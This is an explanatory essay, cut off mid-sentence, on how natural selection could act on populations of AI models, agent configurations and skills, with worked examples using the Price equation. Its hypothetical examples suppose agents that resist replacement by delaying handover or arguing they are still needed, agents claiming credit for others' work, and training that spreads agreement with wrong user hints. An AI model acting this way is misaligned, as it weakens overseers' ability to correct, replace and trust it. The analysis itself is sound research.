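# Natural selection among AI systems: judging a risk that no agent intends

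## What natural selection among AI systems means

Natural selection is the change in a population that occurs when some heritable variants leave more copies than others. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace proposed it in 1858 to explain how species of plants and animals come to differ, and biologists have done most of the research on it since. AI systems also form populations. After a developer trains a model, other people may copy it, adapt it to a new task, build a successor from it, or switch it off. If the systems that people and programs keep copying differ in some lasting way from those that disappear, the make-up of the population changes, whether or not anyone wants it to.

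A whole AI system can spread, and so can any part of it that can be copied, such as a prompt or a set of weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves). A *variant* is a version of such a system or part that differs from others in some trait. A *lineage* is a variant together with all its copies and modified descendants. The *fitness* of a variant is the expected number of copies or descendants it leaves, or the share of computing resources they receive. Fitness does not measure quality, so a mediocre model that ships with every phone is fitter than an excellent one that nobody runs.

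### Lewontin's three conditions

The biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

1. Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation).
2. Individuals that differ survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness).
3. Parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity).

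While these conditions hold, the population will change. They do not require genes, cells or life, or anyone to want or plan the change. Lewontin pointed out that any mechanism of inheritance will do, including a cultural one. Scarcity is not necessary either. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster.

His simplest example involves no organisms. The biochemist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put the building blocks of RNA into a test tube with a copying enzyme and a single RNA molecule as a template. The enzyme made occasional mistakes, and under some conditions the mutant molecules copied faster than the original and took over the mixture. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, its numbers doubled every 2.0 minutes, compared with 4.1 minutes for the original type. Without the chemical,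 both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage. The chemical was a *selection pressure*, meaning any feature of the environment that makes a trait raise or lower fitness. Because a trait can greatly increase fitness in one environment and have no effect in another, a claim about which AI systems are fittest is incomplete without a description of their environment.

Later writers have adjusted the conditions, and some of their changes matter for AI. Lewontin's 1970 wording requires fitness itself to be heritable. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) showed that this is stricter than necessary, because a heritable trait is enough. If tall individuals leave more offspring and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height makes no difference to anyone's fitness from then on. Offspring also need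 only resemble their parents more than they resemble individuals picked at random. *Heredity* is therefore the tendency of copies and descendants to share the traits of what they were made from, and a heavily modified model can still show it.

Godfrey-Smith also sees no reason to require that variation be random, or to treat natural and artificial selection as different in theory. This matters for AI because "natural" selection can then include the deliberate choices of engineers who alter models and customers who pick them. Darwin described a case between natural selection and deliberate breeding, which he called unconscious selection. His example in *On the Origin of Species* (Darwin Online) is a man who keeps pointers, gets the best dogs he can and breeds from his own best ones, with no wish or expectation of altering the breed. Darwin thought this kind of selection more important for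 his purpose than the deliberate work of eminent breeders. A company that replaces one AI assistant with another because the second finishes more tickets is in much the same position as this dog owner.

The conditions are a good first test, but not an infallible one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives a counterexample from the philosopher Samir Okasha that is easy to adapt to AI systems. In the AI version, some assistants ask before deleting files. Companies make many copies of some of these assistants but remove the habit from the copies, while hobbyists make only a few, faithful copies of others. Assistants with the habit tend to be copied more, and the habit tends to pass from source to copy, yet it need not become more common. Okasha's solution is to require that the variants that leave many copies be the same ones whose copies have the trait.

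A population can also change for reasons other than selection. If a popular tutorial happens to use one of two equally good models, that model's share may rise. *Random drift* is change in a population's make-up due to chance alone. A developer may also push an update to every running copy overnight, which is redesign. *Selection-driven change* is the part of the total change that is due to fitness differences.

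### A worked example

Take 1,000 running copies of an assistant. Ten are of variant A and 990 of variant B, so A starts at 1% of the population. In each generation, which is one round of copying, A grows by 10% and B by 5%. All copies are exact. The ratio of A to B starts at 1 to 99, and every generation multiplies it by 1.10/1.05, or about 1.048. A passes half when that factor, compounded over *t* generations, exceeds 99:

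(1.10/1.05)^*t* > 99, so *t* > ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.05) ≈ 98.8

The first whole generation past that point is the 99th.

| Generation | Copies of A | Copies of B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| 50 | about 1,170 | about 11,350 | 9% |
| 99 | about 125,300 | about 124,000 | 50.3% |
| 150 | about 16.2 million | about 1.5 million | 92% |

For the first fifty generations an observer would notice little, because A still makes up less than a tenth of the population and B is growing. By the time B loses its majority it has grown 125-fold, and no copy of A has done anything to a copy of B.

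Nobody chose the result either. Suppose A differs from B only in that it ends each job by suggesting another, so users start slightly more copies of it. Each user decided whether to accept a suggestion, but none could decide the makeup of the whole population. "Selection favoured A" is shorthand for the arithmetic in the table.

The example assumes that the growth rates hold steady for 99 generations, but a developer could notice A at generation 60 and withdraw it. It also leaves out differences in how long a generation takes. Godfrey-Smith describes a case in which every individual of both types leaves exactly two offspring, but one type takes a day and the other takes two. The first type doubles daily while the second grows by a factor of about 1.41 a day, so the first takes over although no individual has more offspring than any other. Comparing the fitness of two AI lineages therefore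 requires counting copies over the same period, especially if one lineage gets a new version every week and the other every year.

### Selection and optimizers

The population in the example filled up with A without trying to. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a definition that shows why. It defines an *optimizer* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective the system itself explicitly represents. A program that plans ahead by comparing possible moves is an optimizer. So is the algorithm that trains a neural network, since it searches through possible weights for ones that improve a score the programmers wrote down. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very reliably, but it is not an optimizer, because the person who designed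 it did the searching. On this view, good results alone do not show that anything was aiming at them, so one has to look at the mechanism.

The worked example has no such mechanism. No file held the instruction "make A common", and nothing compared a future full of A with a future full of B. Fitness was a count that an observer could make afterwards. Critics raised a version of this worry with Darwin, objecting that "selection" implies conscious choice and that plants have no volition. He answered, in the 1861 text at Darwin Online, that the term is literally a misnomer but a harmless one. He noted that chemists spoke of the "elective affinities" of elements without supposing that an acid elects anything, and that no one complains when an author says that gravity rules the planets.

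The terminology is not fully settled. Hubinger and colleagues describe evolution, to a first approximation, as selecting organisms by an objective, but only as an evocative analogy. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski argues that "optimization" covers two different things. A selection process tries many options and keeps the good ones. A control process, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, gets only one path through the world and has to steer as it goes. Demski counts natural selection as the first kind, a simple filter that becomes powerful through repetition.

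Much of this disagreement is about what "optimizer" means. Both accounts allow that selection can produce things remarkably well fitted to their surroundings without having a plan. The practical difference is that a planner with a model of the world can discard a bad plan before carrying it out, whereas selection can only act on variants that already exist and have done well or badly. In the rest of this discussion, "optimizer" has the narrow sense used by Hubinger and colleagues.

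A process without goals can still produce things that have them. On one account, most organisms run on preset rules that evolution has filtered; plants are the usual example. Humans also plan, and they plan for goals of their own. People who decide against having children, for example, pursue something they care about even though they do badly by the standard of genetic fitness. Selection among AI systems might likewise produce systems with goals, and those goals might have nothing to do with being copied.

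### The claim, and two questions about it

The claim assessed here is that competition will favour self-propagating, power-seeking AI systems even if no one wants them. The best-known version is Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), in which the competitors are companies and militaries. In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a related warning about "evolvable AI". *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, summarises that warning from their side.

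The philosopher Maarten Boudry answered in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that selection does not by itself make AI selfish or dangerous, because the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Both sides distinguish a *breeder scenario*, in which humans set the criteria of success and control which AI systems are reproduced, from an *ecosystem scenario*, in which an open environment that no one controls determines what spreads. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry write in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that Boudry accepts that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but disputes how close it is. They accept in turn that the self-copying already seen in some AI systems is not yet a product of evolution.

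Showing that natural selection acts on a population of AI systems would not settle whether the population is an agent or only a process. Everyday language blurs this distinction. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, notes that popular culture turns evolution into a "mother nature" who chooses the best traits and discards the worst. Biologists do find it useful to treat some things as if they were agents, but according to a summary of Okasha's *Concepts of Agency in Biology*, these are usually organisms, and sometimes genes or groups, rather than the evolutionary process. A population of AI systems might or might not be a *collective agent*, meaning a group whose joint behaviour is well predicted by treating it as one agent with goals and beliefs of its own.

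### Spreading, seeking power and doing harm

The claim combines several traits that can occur separately. A system is *self-propagating* if it tends to cause more copies of itself to exist or persist, by any route, including human choices. It is *power-seeking* if it tends to gain resources, access or influence beyond what its assigned task needs. Neither definition includes harm. In this literature, *selfish* means spreading at the expense of others and doesn't imply motive or awareness. Hendrycks applies the term to the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that drives an infected ant to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat both. He also applies it to an AI system that automates a task and leaves someone without a job.

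Cattle are the standard example of spreading without seeking power. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich cite the figure that humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the total mass of mammals. Livestock spread because people bred them, often for docility, and not because they dominated anyone. An AI product that spreads because it does what its users ask would be a similar case.

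Something can cause harm without ambition or intelligence. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research notes that the rabies virus manipulates its mammalian hosts with almost no cognitive ability. A system can also cause harm without spreading. A faulty diagnostic system in a single hospital can injure patients even if no one ever copies it.

An AI system might seek power for reasons unrelated to selection. According to the instrumental convergence argument, which Boudry and Friederich set aside, resources and self-preservation are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system might seek them without having evolved to do so. Finding an AI system acquiring access it does not need would therefore be worrying, but it would not be evidence of natural selection. Power-seeking could even lower a system's fitness if customers drop assistants that behave this way.

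The argument from selection therefore depends on showing that power-seeking raises fitness in the environment AI systems actually face, and that the power gained leaves people worse off. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry give a shorter argument that doesn't involve power-seeking. They argue that AI systems and humans draw on common resources, so an efficient self-replicating system will sooner or later divert some that people need to survive. That would be enough to cause harm if nobody could limit the copying. Cattle also use a lot of land and water, but their owners decide how many there are.

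## Deciding whether a population of AI systems can evolve

Deciding whether a population of AI systems can evolve requires first identifying the unit that people or programs copy. An assistant usually combines a model's weights, perhaps some extra training, a prompt, tools and files of notes. If a company moves its assistant's prompt and notes to a new model and deletes the old one, the prompt and notes remain in use and there is one fewer copy of the old weights, but the number of assistants stays the same.

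Biologists distinguish the replicator, which gets copied, from its vehicle, the body that carries it. The definition in *Life as a Categorical Information-Handling System* covers anything that produces copies of itself "directly or indirectly" while preserving its structure, which includes a file that people copy for their own reasons. A practical test is to change one unit, copy it, and see whether the change appears in the copy. If it does, the unit can carry heredity, and the assessor can then ask what copies it, how faithfully, where variation comes from and how long a generation lasts.

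### Weights and the models people make from them

Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them exactly in the time it takes to download the file. Variation arises when people build on a copy. They may *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on new examples, or add an *adapter*, a small file of extra weights that leaves the original weights unchanged. They may also *quantize* it, storing the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware, or *merge* it with another model by combining their weights. Quantizing can take minutes or hours, and extensive fine-tuning can take weeks.

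*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them, and found that adapters and quantized versions were far less likely than fine-tunes to have descendants. One IBM model, for example, had five fine-tunes and 13 quantized versions as children. Only two of these 18 had children themselves, and both were fine-tunes. Merges were rarer, and they complicate the counting because a merged model has two or more parents.

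The essay *Darwin's LLMs* proposes a smaller unit. By analogy with genes, it treats the replicator as the specific traits and patterns of weights that make a model more likely to be copied. This works when people can copy a part separately, as they can with an adapter. But an ordinary download copies the whole file, so patterns that don't make a model more popular spread along with those that do. For most open models, the whole set of weights is therefore the safer choice of unit.

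### Agent configurations

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with tools, and much of what distinguishes one agent from another is stored outside the model's weights. For example, in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, text files define each agent's behaviour, and the agent reads the one describing its identity at the start of every session (Bau Lab, *OpenClaw AI Agents*). Its memory is also in plain files on the user's disk, and the owner can swap the underlying model (UNU, *The Lobster in the Machine*).

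The post *Personality Self-Replicators* estimates that the files that make an OpenClaw agent unique total about 50 kilobytes. Over a slow home connection, even a megabyte of such text takes about a second to upload, whereas a terabyte of model weights would take about nine days. A new machine can download the rest of the framework from a public site and rent the model from a provider, so a generation can last less than a minute.

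Copying the files exactly does not guarantee the same performance. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an automated process that improved an agent's harness, the software and instructions around its model, for Anthropic's Opus. With Google's Gemini, the improved harness scored 68.41 on workspace tasks, while the original harness scored 73.89. The model is therefore part of the harness's environment, and changing it can change which variant does better.

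Both owners and agents introduce variation by editing the files. An agent may draw too general a lesson from one task and write it into memory, where it misleads later runs even though the weights haven't changed. *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026) tries to correct this problem. Unlike living things, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, evolvable AI could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for a beneficial random mutation.

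The best data on how parts of configurations spread concern *skills*, folders of instructions and sometimes scripts that an agent loads when needed. *GitSkills* (2026), a dataset from the code-sharing site GitHub, found that 50.5% of skill files were byte-for-byte copies of another file. *Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) used the dated history of these files to reconstruct 2.19 million occasions on which a repository (a project's folder of files) acquired a skill. One skill, a set of web design guidelines, reached 972 repositories over 12 generations of copying. Although copying a folder is almost instant, new skills took weeks to spread, reaching few of their eventual adopters in the first week.

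Only 20.9% of the copies incorporated a later edit to their source, so old and new versions exist side by side and selection can act on their differences. Skills that people copied into folders for other agents often still referred to tools that only Anthropic's Claude Code provides. The reconstructed dates are more reliable than the reconstructed sources. In a check against installation records, 94.6% of dates were within a week of the recorded one, but the method identified the recorded source in only 26.7% of cases. When it missed the recorded source, it usually identified a large catalog instead.

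Changes to skills tend to be small. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agent Skills Evolve*, studied 84,200 skills and 750,898 changes to them. Most changes added to or refined a skill, few reorganised one, and only a small subset of skills was edited frequently. They included only files with more than three recorded changes, so skills in general probably change even less.

Even here, the individual skill can be the wrong unit to assess. Seddik found that repositories copied whole catalogs of skills far more often than single skills. A mediocre skill in a popular catalog will spread because of the other skills in it, and an assessor who assumed that each skill competes on its merits would wrongly credit it with an advantage.

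### Repeated text and imitated designs

A pattern of text can also spread without depending on any particular model or agent. Users paste prompts, models repeat phrases, and developers train new models on text that older ones produced. Pasting copies a prompt exactly. Variation comes from rewording, which may keep only the gist, and from models responding differently to the same words. A generation lasts minutes when the pattern passes from one chat to another, and months when it passes through training. *Persona self-replication experiment* reports that even a persona, a consistent character that a model takes on, can reappear in a different model.

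Looking for repeated words will miss some traits that pass between models. *Darwin's LLMs* describes research at Anthropic in which a model passed its preference for owls to another model through training data made up only of numbers.

Developers also imitate designs without copying any file. Anthropic introduced the skill format in October 2025, according to Huang and colleagues. Within ten months it had appeared in 259,596 repositories, by Seddik's count, and rival coding agents such as Codex and Cursor used it too. Engineers who adopt a design build their own version, so fidelity is low and much of the variation is deliberate. A generation lasts as long as it takes to build and release a product. Designs are the hardest unit to trace, because two firms with the same problem may independently develop the same design.

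Several of these units can be right for the same software. A reader of *Personality Self-Replicators* commented that every natural type of AI identity corresponds to an agent that can try to replicate itself. The choice of unit depends on the trait. The assessor should follow weights if the worry is a weakness left by training, and configurations if the worry is an instruction in a prompt for an agent to keep itself running.

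### How much fine-tuned models inherit

Heredity requires offspring to resemble their parents more than they resemble random individuals, and there is enough data on open models to check this. Laufer and colleagues tested something close to it by comparing models' metadata, which records facts such as a model's task, languages and licence. Models from the same family were much more alike than random pairs, and more distantly related models were generally less similar.

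Inheritance was far from perfect. Across 320,065 parent–child pairs, the licence changed in 14.98%. The task changed in 23% of the pairs that the researchers examined for it. If those rates held in every generation and nothing ever changed back, the share of lines of descent still carrying the original label after *n* generations would be:

licence: 0.85^*n*, or about 44% after five generations

task: 0.77^*n*, or about 27% after five generations

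Some family trees were nearly 40 generations deep, so a founding model's label may be a poor guide to its remote descendants. Matching labels are also weak evidence of descent by themselves, because over 60% of reported licences are permissive and unrelated models will often share one.

Sibling models were more alike than parents and children. Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern, because a child would differ from its parent by one set of changes and from its sibling by two. Laufer and colleagues infer that developers tend to change models in the same direction. For instance, fine-tuned versions of a multilingual model often list only English. About 30% of derivative models also have documentation containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", which probably comes from the software used to make them. Siblings can share such a phrase without having inherited it, so measuring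 heredity by comparing siblings would overstate it.

A population can change greatly even if every model has the same number of children, provided the children tend to differ from their parents in the same direction. Licences tended to become more permissive from parent to child, and 84% of the licence changes fitted a single ordering. The researchers interpret such trends as responses to pressures in the environment. That may be right, but developers made these changes when they copied the models, and the changes do not show that models with permissive licences left more descendants.

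Labels also give little information about behaviour. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) came closer to studying behaviour in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, where they built 25 family trees whose true parentage they knew. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probability to the examples it trains on. A child model starts from its parent's weights, so it should keep much of that increase and add another for its own training examples. Using only these probabilities, the method picked the right parent for 74% of models when the researchers had the original training examples, compared with about 17% for guessing in their seven-model trees.

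The trees were small, and the researchers knew every task used in the training, so this accuracy may not carry over to Hugging Face. Still, the result shows that effects of training pass from parent to child and remain detectable. Ogawa and colleagues also cite evidence that weaknesses pass down. Adversarial prompts developed to make one model misbehave worked better on that model's fine-tuned descendants than prompts developed on an unrelated model. This kind of inheritance matters more for judging risk than inheritance of a licence.

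The public family trees are incomplete because developers report a model's parent voluntarily, and nobody verifies what they report. Laufer and colleagues also had to treat different sizes of the same release, such as two Qwen models from Alibaba, as founders of separate families.

### The five-property checklist

Once the unit is clear, the assessor can check whether the conditions for evolution are present. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a list for this purpose. Their letter responds to the warning about evolvable AI from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, and asks of any deployment: "Can this system become a lineage?" They would assess five properties of the whole system around a model:

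1. **Replication:** the system can copy itself or create new instances autonomously.
2. **Heritable persistence:** prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code or policies carry over.
3. **Variation:** rewriting, fine-tuning, merging, tool creation or self-modification produces differences.
4. **Selection pressure:** rewards, benchmarks, engagement, market performance, survival or evasion favour some variants.
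5. **Access to the environment:** the system can act through browsers, command lines, cloud resources, robots or an institution's procedures.

Unlike Lewontin's conditions, the list includes access to the environment. Evolution doesn't require this, as Spiegelman's RNA evolved without leaving its test tube, but access affects what a variant can do and how easily people can stop it. The word "autonomously" makes the first property narrower than Lewontin's conditions, and too narrow, since a model can evolve while people do all the copying, much as a virus evolves while relying on its host's cells. It is better to record separately whether copying happens and who or what does it. In experiments that Müller and colleagues cite, some AI systems have already copied themselves without an explicit prompt.

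The table applies the list, with that adjustment, to three common cases.

| Property | Closed model behind an interface | Open-weight models | Agents that keep memories and rewrite their instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | The provider starts and stops identical copies | Anyone with the file can copy it | Owners copy a few files; an agent with access to a server may do so too |
| Heritable persistence | Exact between running copies; uncertain between releases | Strong, because fine-tunes start from the parent's weights | Strong if new agents receive the edited files, absent if they start from a clean template |
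| Variation | Low: a few versions, all made by the provider | High: many people fine-tune, quantize and merge | High: owners and agents both make edits |
| Selection pressure | Sales and test results, acting through the provider's decisions | Usefulness, cost, licence and ease of modification | Whether owners keep, copy or delete an agent |
| Access to the environment | Whatever tools the provider or customer connects | Depends on who runs the model | Often broad: files, messages, accounts and the web |
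| Can the population evolve? | Barely, while one provider controls every copy | Yes, with people doing the copying | Yes, if edited files spread to other agents |

The first two cases differ most in what happens to old variants. The provider of a closed model can fix or replace every copy at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers of open-weight models cannot recall copies that others have downloaded, or guarantee that users will install an update. People can therefore keep making new variants from a model after its developer wants to withdraw it.

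The third case is easy to misjudge. Rana and Singh use Continual Harness, a system in which an agent refines its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run, to illustrate the urgency of their proposal. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes a version in which some of the agent's notes last for a single session and others carry over to later ones. The base prompt never changes, and the software records every edit so that the user can undo it. A single agent of this kind has persistence and variation, but it is learning, as an animal does during its life. There is no evidence yet that one variant leaves more copies than another.

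Suppose instead that a company runs a hundred such agents, and every Friday copies the notes of the ten most productive into the other ninety. This meets all the conditions for evolution, and a note that makes agents look productive will spread whether or not they are productive. If the company resets all hundred to the same template every night, the agents may vary a great deal during the day, but none of their edits are passed on.

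Rana and Singh present no data, and their list has no scoring system. The list works best as a screen. If a unit's variants do not differ, or their differences do not carry over to copies, natural selection cannot change that unit, and the assessor can move on to another. If all the conditions hold, the population can evolve, but the assessor cannot tell from the list how fast or in what direction.

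### Common mistakes

One mistake is to count users as offspring. *Darwin's LLMs*, which argues that language models already meet Lewontin's conditions, cites popular models' millions of downloads as evidence of selection. A download does make a copy, but one machine may fetch the same file many times, and most copies never give rise to a new model. In the data from Laufer and colleagues, the most downloaded model was a detector of explicit images, while the model with the most children was the image generator FLUX.1-dev. Seddik found that GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like, were nearly useless for telling which repositories others copied skills from.

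Counts of downloads and of derivative models sometimes agree, but an assessor needs both to know whether they do. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks open models, found that Alibaba's Qwen models had 153.6 million downloads in February 2026, more than twice the combined total of the next eight major developers. They were also the basis of 69% of new derivative models that month. For closed models, the number of customers is an even poorer measure of the number of copies, because one running copy can serve many people. Customers are part of the environment, because their demand may lead the provider to start more copies. If fitness means a share of computing resources, an assessor should measure computing time.

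A population needs variants that exist at the same time, so successive releases from one firm do not necessarily form one. If version 3 replaces version 2 everywhere on the same day, the change is redesign, even if the firm learned from its customers. Old and new versions could form a population if customers can choose between them, and so could rival firms' products. The candidate models that a firm trains and mostly discards before a release could also form one, although the firm is clearly selecting among them, as a breeder would.

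The third mistake is to assume heredity where developers train each generation from scratch. A model that starts from random weights inherits none from its predecessor, even if it has the same name and manner. The resemblance may come from the same data, code and staff. The test is again whether a change to the old model would have shown up in the new one. It might have if the developer trained the new model partly on the old one's outputs, as in the example of the owls. *Prime Agent* notes that its records of agents' work can serve as training data for later models, so traits could pass between generations this way even when weights do not. If only the training method carried over, the lineage is one of designs, which the engineers copied by reusing the method.

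## Measuring how far selection is changing a trait

A population that meets all the conditions for evolution may still change slowly, or for reasons unrelated to selection. Suppose that some of a company's AI agents resist being replaced. They delay handing over their files or argue that they are still needed when the company prepares to switch them off. Last quarter 10% of the agents resisted, and this quarter 12% do. The resistant agents may have left more copies, an update may have made other agents resistant, or the rise may be due to chance.

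Biologists use an equation that George Price published in 1970 to separate selection from other causes of change.

### The Price equation

Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives the equation by comparing two groups, "parents" and "offspring". An agent that simply keeps running can count as its own offspring. The comparison needs three numbers for each parent:

- *z* is the parent's value for the trait. If an agent either has the trait or lacks it, *z* is 1 or 0, and the average of *z* is the share of agents that have it.
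- *w* is the parent's relative fitness, meaning its number of offspring divided by the average number per parent. The average of *w* is therefore always 1.
- Δ*z* is the average trait value of the parent's offspring minus the parent's own value.

Write E( ) for an average over all parents. A parent with twice the usual number of offspring counts twice in the offspring's average, so that average is E(*w*(*z* + Δ*z*)). Subtracting the parents' average, E(*z*), gives the change:

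change in the mean = E(*wz*) − E(*z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

Because E(*w*) is 1, E(*z*) is the same as E(*w*)E(*z*). The first two terms are then E(*wz*) − E(*w*)E(*z*), which is the definition of the covariance of *w* and *z*. This gives the Price equation:

change in the mean = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

The covariance term measures selection, and is positive when parents with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. The transmission term measures how offspring differ from their own parents, whether through retraining, editing or faulty copying.

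Like Lewontin's conditions, the equation covers any kind of inheritance, and *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* applies it to learning and culture. But the equation requires every offspring to have a parent, and Gardner assigns each offspring exactly one. For organisms with two parents, Gardner counts successful gametes instead, and an assessor could similarly credit half of a merged model to each of its sources. Agents built from scratch have no parent in the population, so the assessor has to count them separately, or their arrival will distort both terms.

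Some critics call the equation empty because it follows from definitions and would hold for any population. Gardner reports that they compare it to footballers who, when asked how they will win, answer that they will score more goals than the other team. Gardner accepts that the equation yields no predictions without further assumptions, but defends it as a general definition of selection. Someone judging a population of AI systems can use it to divide a change that has already happened into a part due to selection and a part due to transmission.

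### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 agents resist replacement. These leave an average of 1.3 copies each, and the other 9,000 leave an average of 1.0. The next generation has 1,300 + 9,000 = 10,300 agents. If every copy is exact, the share that resists replacement rises from 10% to 1,300/10,300, or 12.6%.

The Price equation gives the same result. Average fitness is 1.03, so relative fitness is 1.3/1.03 ≈ 1.262 for agents with the habit and 1.0/1.03 ≈ 0.971 for the rest. For a trait that agents either have or lack, the covariance is the share with it, times the share without it, times the difference in relative fitness:

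0.1 × 0.9 × (1.262 − 0.971) ≈ 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points

Now suppose the company retrains new copies, and this removes the habit from a quarter of the 1,300 that would have carried it. That leaves 975 with the habit out of 10,300, or 9.5%. The table shows the result for other rates of removal.

| Copies that lose the habit in retraining | Selection term (points) | Transmission term (points) | New share |
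|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2.62 | 0 | 12.6% |
| 15% | +2.62 | −1.89 | 10.7% |
| 20.8% | +2.62 | −2.62 | 10.0% |
| 25% | +2.62 | −3.16 | 9.5% |

Selection is equally strong in every row. An observer who saw only the fall from 10% to 9.5% might conclude that nothing favoured the habit and that the retraining was unnecessary. If the retraining then stopped, the share would start to rise again in the next generation.

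The break-even rate of removal is 1 minus average fitness divided by the fitness of agents with the habit, here 1 − 1.03/1.3, or 20.8%. The rate falls as the habit spreads, from 23.1% when the habit is very rare to 11.5% when half the agents have it, because average fitness gets closer to 1.3. If the fitness values stay the same and retraining removes the habit from 15% of copies, the habit will spread to 35% of the population and stay there. Eliminating it takes a rate above 23.1%, and even at 25% the share takes 65 generations to fall from 10% to below 1%.

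Two people can analyse the same records correctly and report different amounts of selection if they use different versions of the equation. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* uses a version that compares parents' fitness with their offspring's trait and does not weight the transmission term by fitness. With removal at 25%, that version gives +1.97 points for selection and −2.50 for transmission, while the first version gives +2.62 and −3.16. The total is −0.53 in both versions. Anyone comparing measurements from different teams should check that the teams used the same version.

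The selection term can also be small when selection pressure is strong. Gardner shows that the term equals the slope of the best straight line relating fitness to the trait, multiplied by the variance of the trait. For a trait that agents either have or lack, the variance is the share with it times the share without it. The same product appears in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026), which describes people who copy one another's choice between using AI and relying on their own skill. In that model, payoffs can shift the shares only when two people who have chosen differently compare themselves. If fitness stays at 1.3 for agents with a habit and 1.0 for those without it, one generation of selection raises the habit's share by 0.3 percentage points when 1% of agents have it, 6.5 points at 50%, and 2.1 points at 90%. An early measurement should therefore include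 the difference in fitness as well as the change in share.

### Traits that spread by association

A positive selection term shows that agents with a trait leave more copies, but the trait may not be why. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, measured this effect during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that scores a model's answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely. Their population is the possible answers to prompts, not AI systems. An answer's relative fitness is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. An answer that agrees with the user does so whichever version of the model wrote it, so the transmission term for such a trait is zero.

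The researchers trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding it only for correct answers. In most runs, they added a hint from the user to each question. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. Afterwards they gave the models 512 questions with wrong hints and checked whether changing the hint changed the answer.

Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time came to follow almost every wrong hint. In runs where hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, and in runs trained without hints, the hint had almost no effect by the end. The researchers' example question has four options, so a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess. When hints were useful, agreeing with the user correlated with being correct, and training reinforced both. When Soubki and colleagues added up the selection term over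 100 training steps, the total matched the measured change to within 0.033, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

They call this *trait hitchhiking* and compare it with a Soviet experiment that began in 1959. Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats.

The method also worked for traits inside a model. In a second experiment, on 15 features of another Qwen model's internal activity, predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98. The researchers got this result by freezing the layers in which they measured the features, which they say may be impractical in realistic training. Both models were small, and the calculation uses the model from both before and after each step, so it can account for a change only after it has happened. Still, this is the most direct test so far of the Price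 equation on language models.

The company's agents could have the same problem. Agents with long memory files may be both better at their jobs and more inclined to object to being replaced. Managers would copy them for their work, and the objections would spread too. An experiment can show whether managers favor the habit of objecting itself or whether it spreads only because it accompanies good work. In 1982 the biologist Malte Andersson cut tail feathers from some male widowbirds and glued them onto others, and the males with lengthened tails had more success in mating. Such a test is easier with AI agents, because the company can run pairs that differ only in the habit and record which ones managers keep.

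### Selection within and between groups

The selection term for a whole population can also hide opposing trends. Gardner shows how to divide it into selection between groups and selection within them. For example, the groups could be two companies with 100 agents each, and the trait could be claiming credit for other agents' work.

| | Agents that claim credit | Other agents | Copies left by the first kind | Copies left by the second | Share claiming credit |
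|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 20 | 80 | 33 | 120 | 20% → 21.6% |
| Company B | 80 | 20 | 88 | 20 | 80% → 81.5% |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 121 | 140 | 50% → 46.4% |

Agents that claim credit leave 10% more copies than their colleagues in both companies, so the habit becomes more common in each. It becomes rarer in the two companies combined, because company A, which has fewer such agents, grows faster. Selection within companies adds 1.53 points, and selection between them subtracts 5.17. Someone who audited only one company would get the direction of change wrong for the whole population. If company B could no longer lose ground to A, perhaps because both had long-term contracts, only selection within companies would remain.

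### When chance outweighs selection

Random drift also changes a trait's share, and its effect depends on the number of independent choices about what to copy. Suppose ten developers each run one agent, and one of the ten agents resists replacement. Each developer picks one of the ten to copy for the next generation. The habit still gives a fitness of 1.3 against 1.0, so each developer has a 12.6% chance of picking the agent that has it. There is about a 26% chance (0.874 to the tenth power) that nobody picks it and the trait disappears after one generation, despite its 30% advantage.

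If *N* choices are independent and each has probability *p* of going to an agent with the trait, the standard deviation of the resulting share is:

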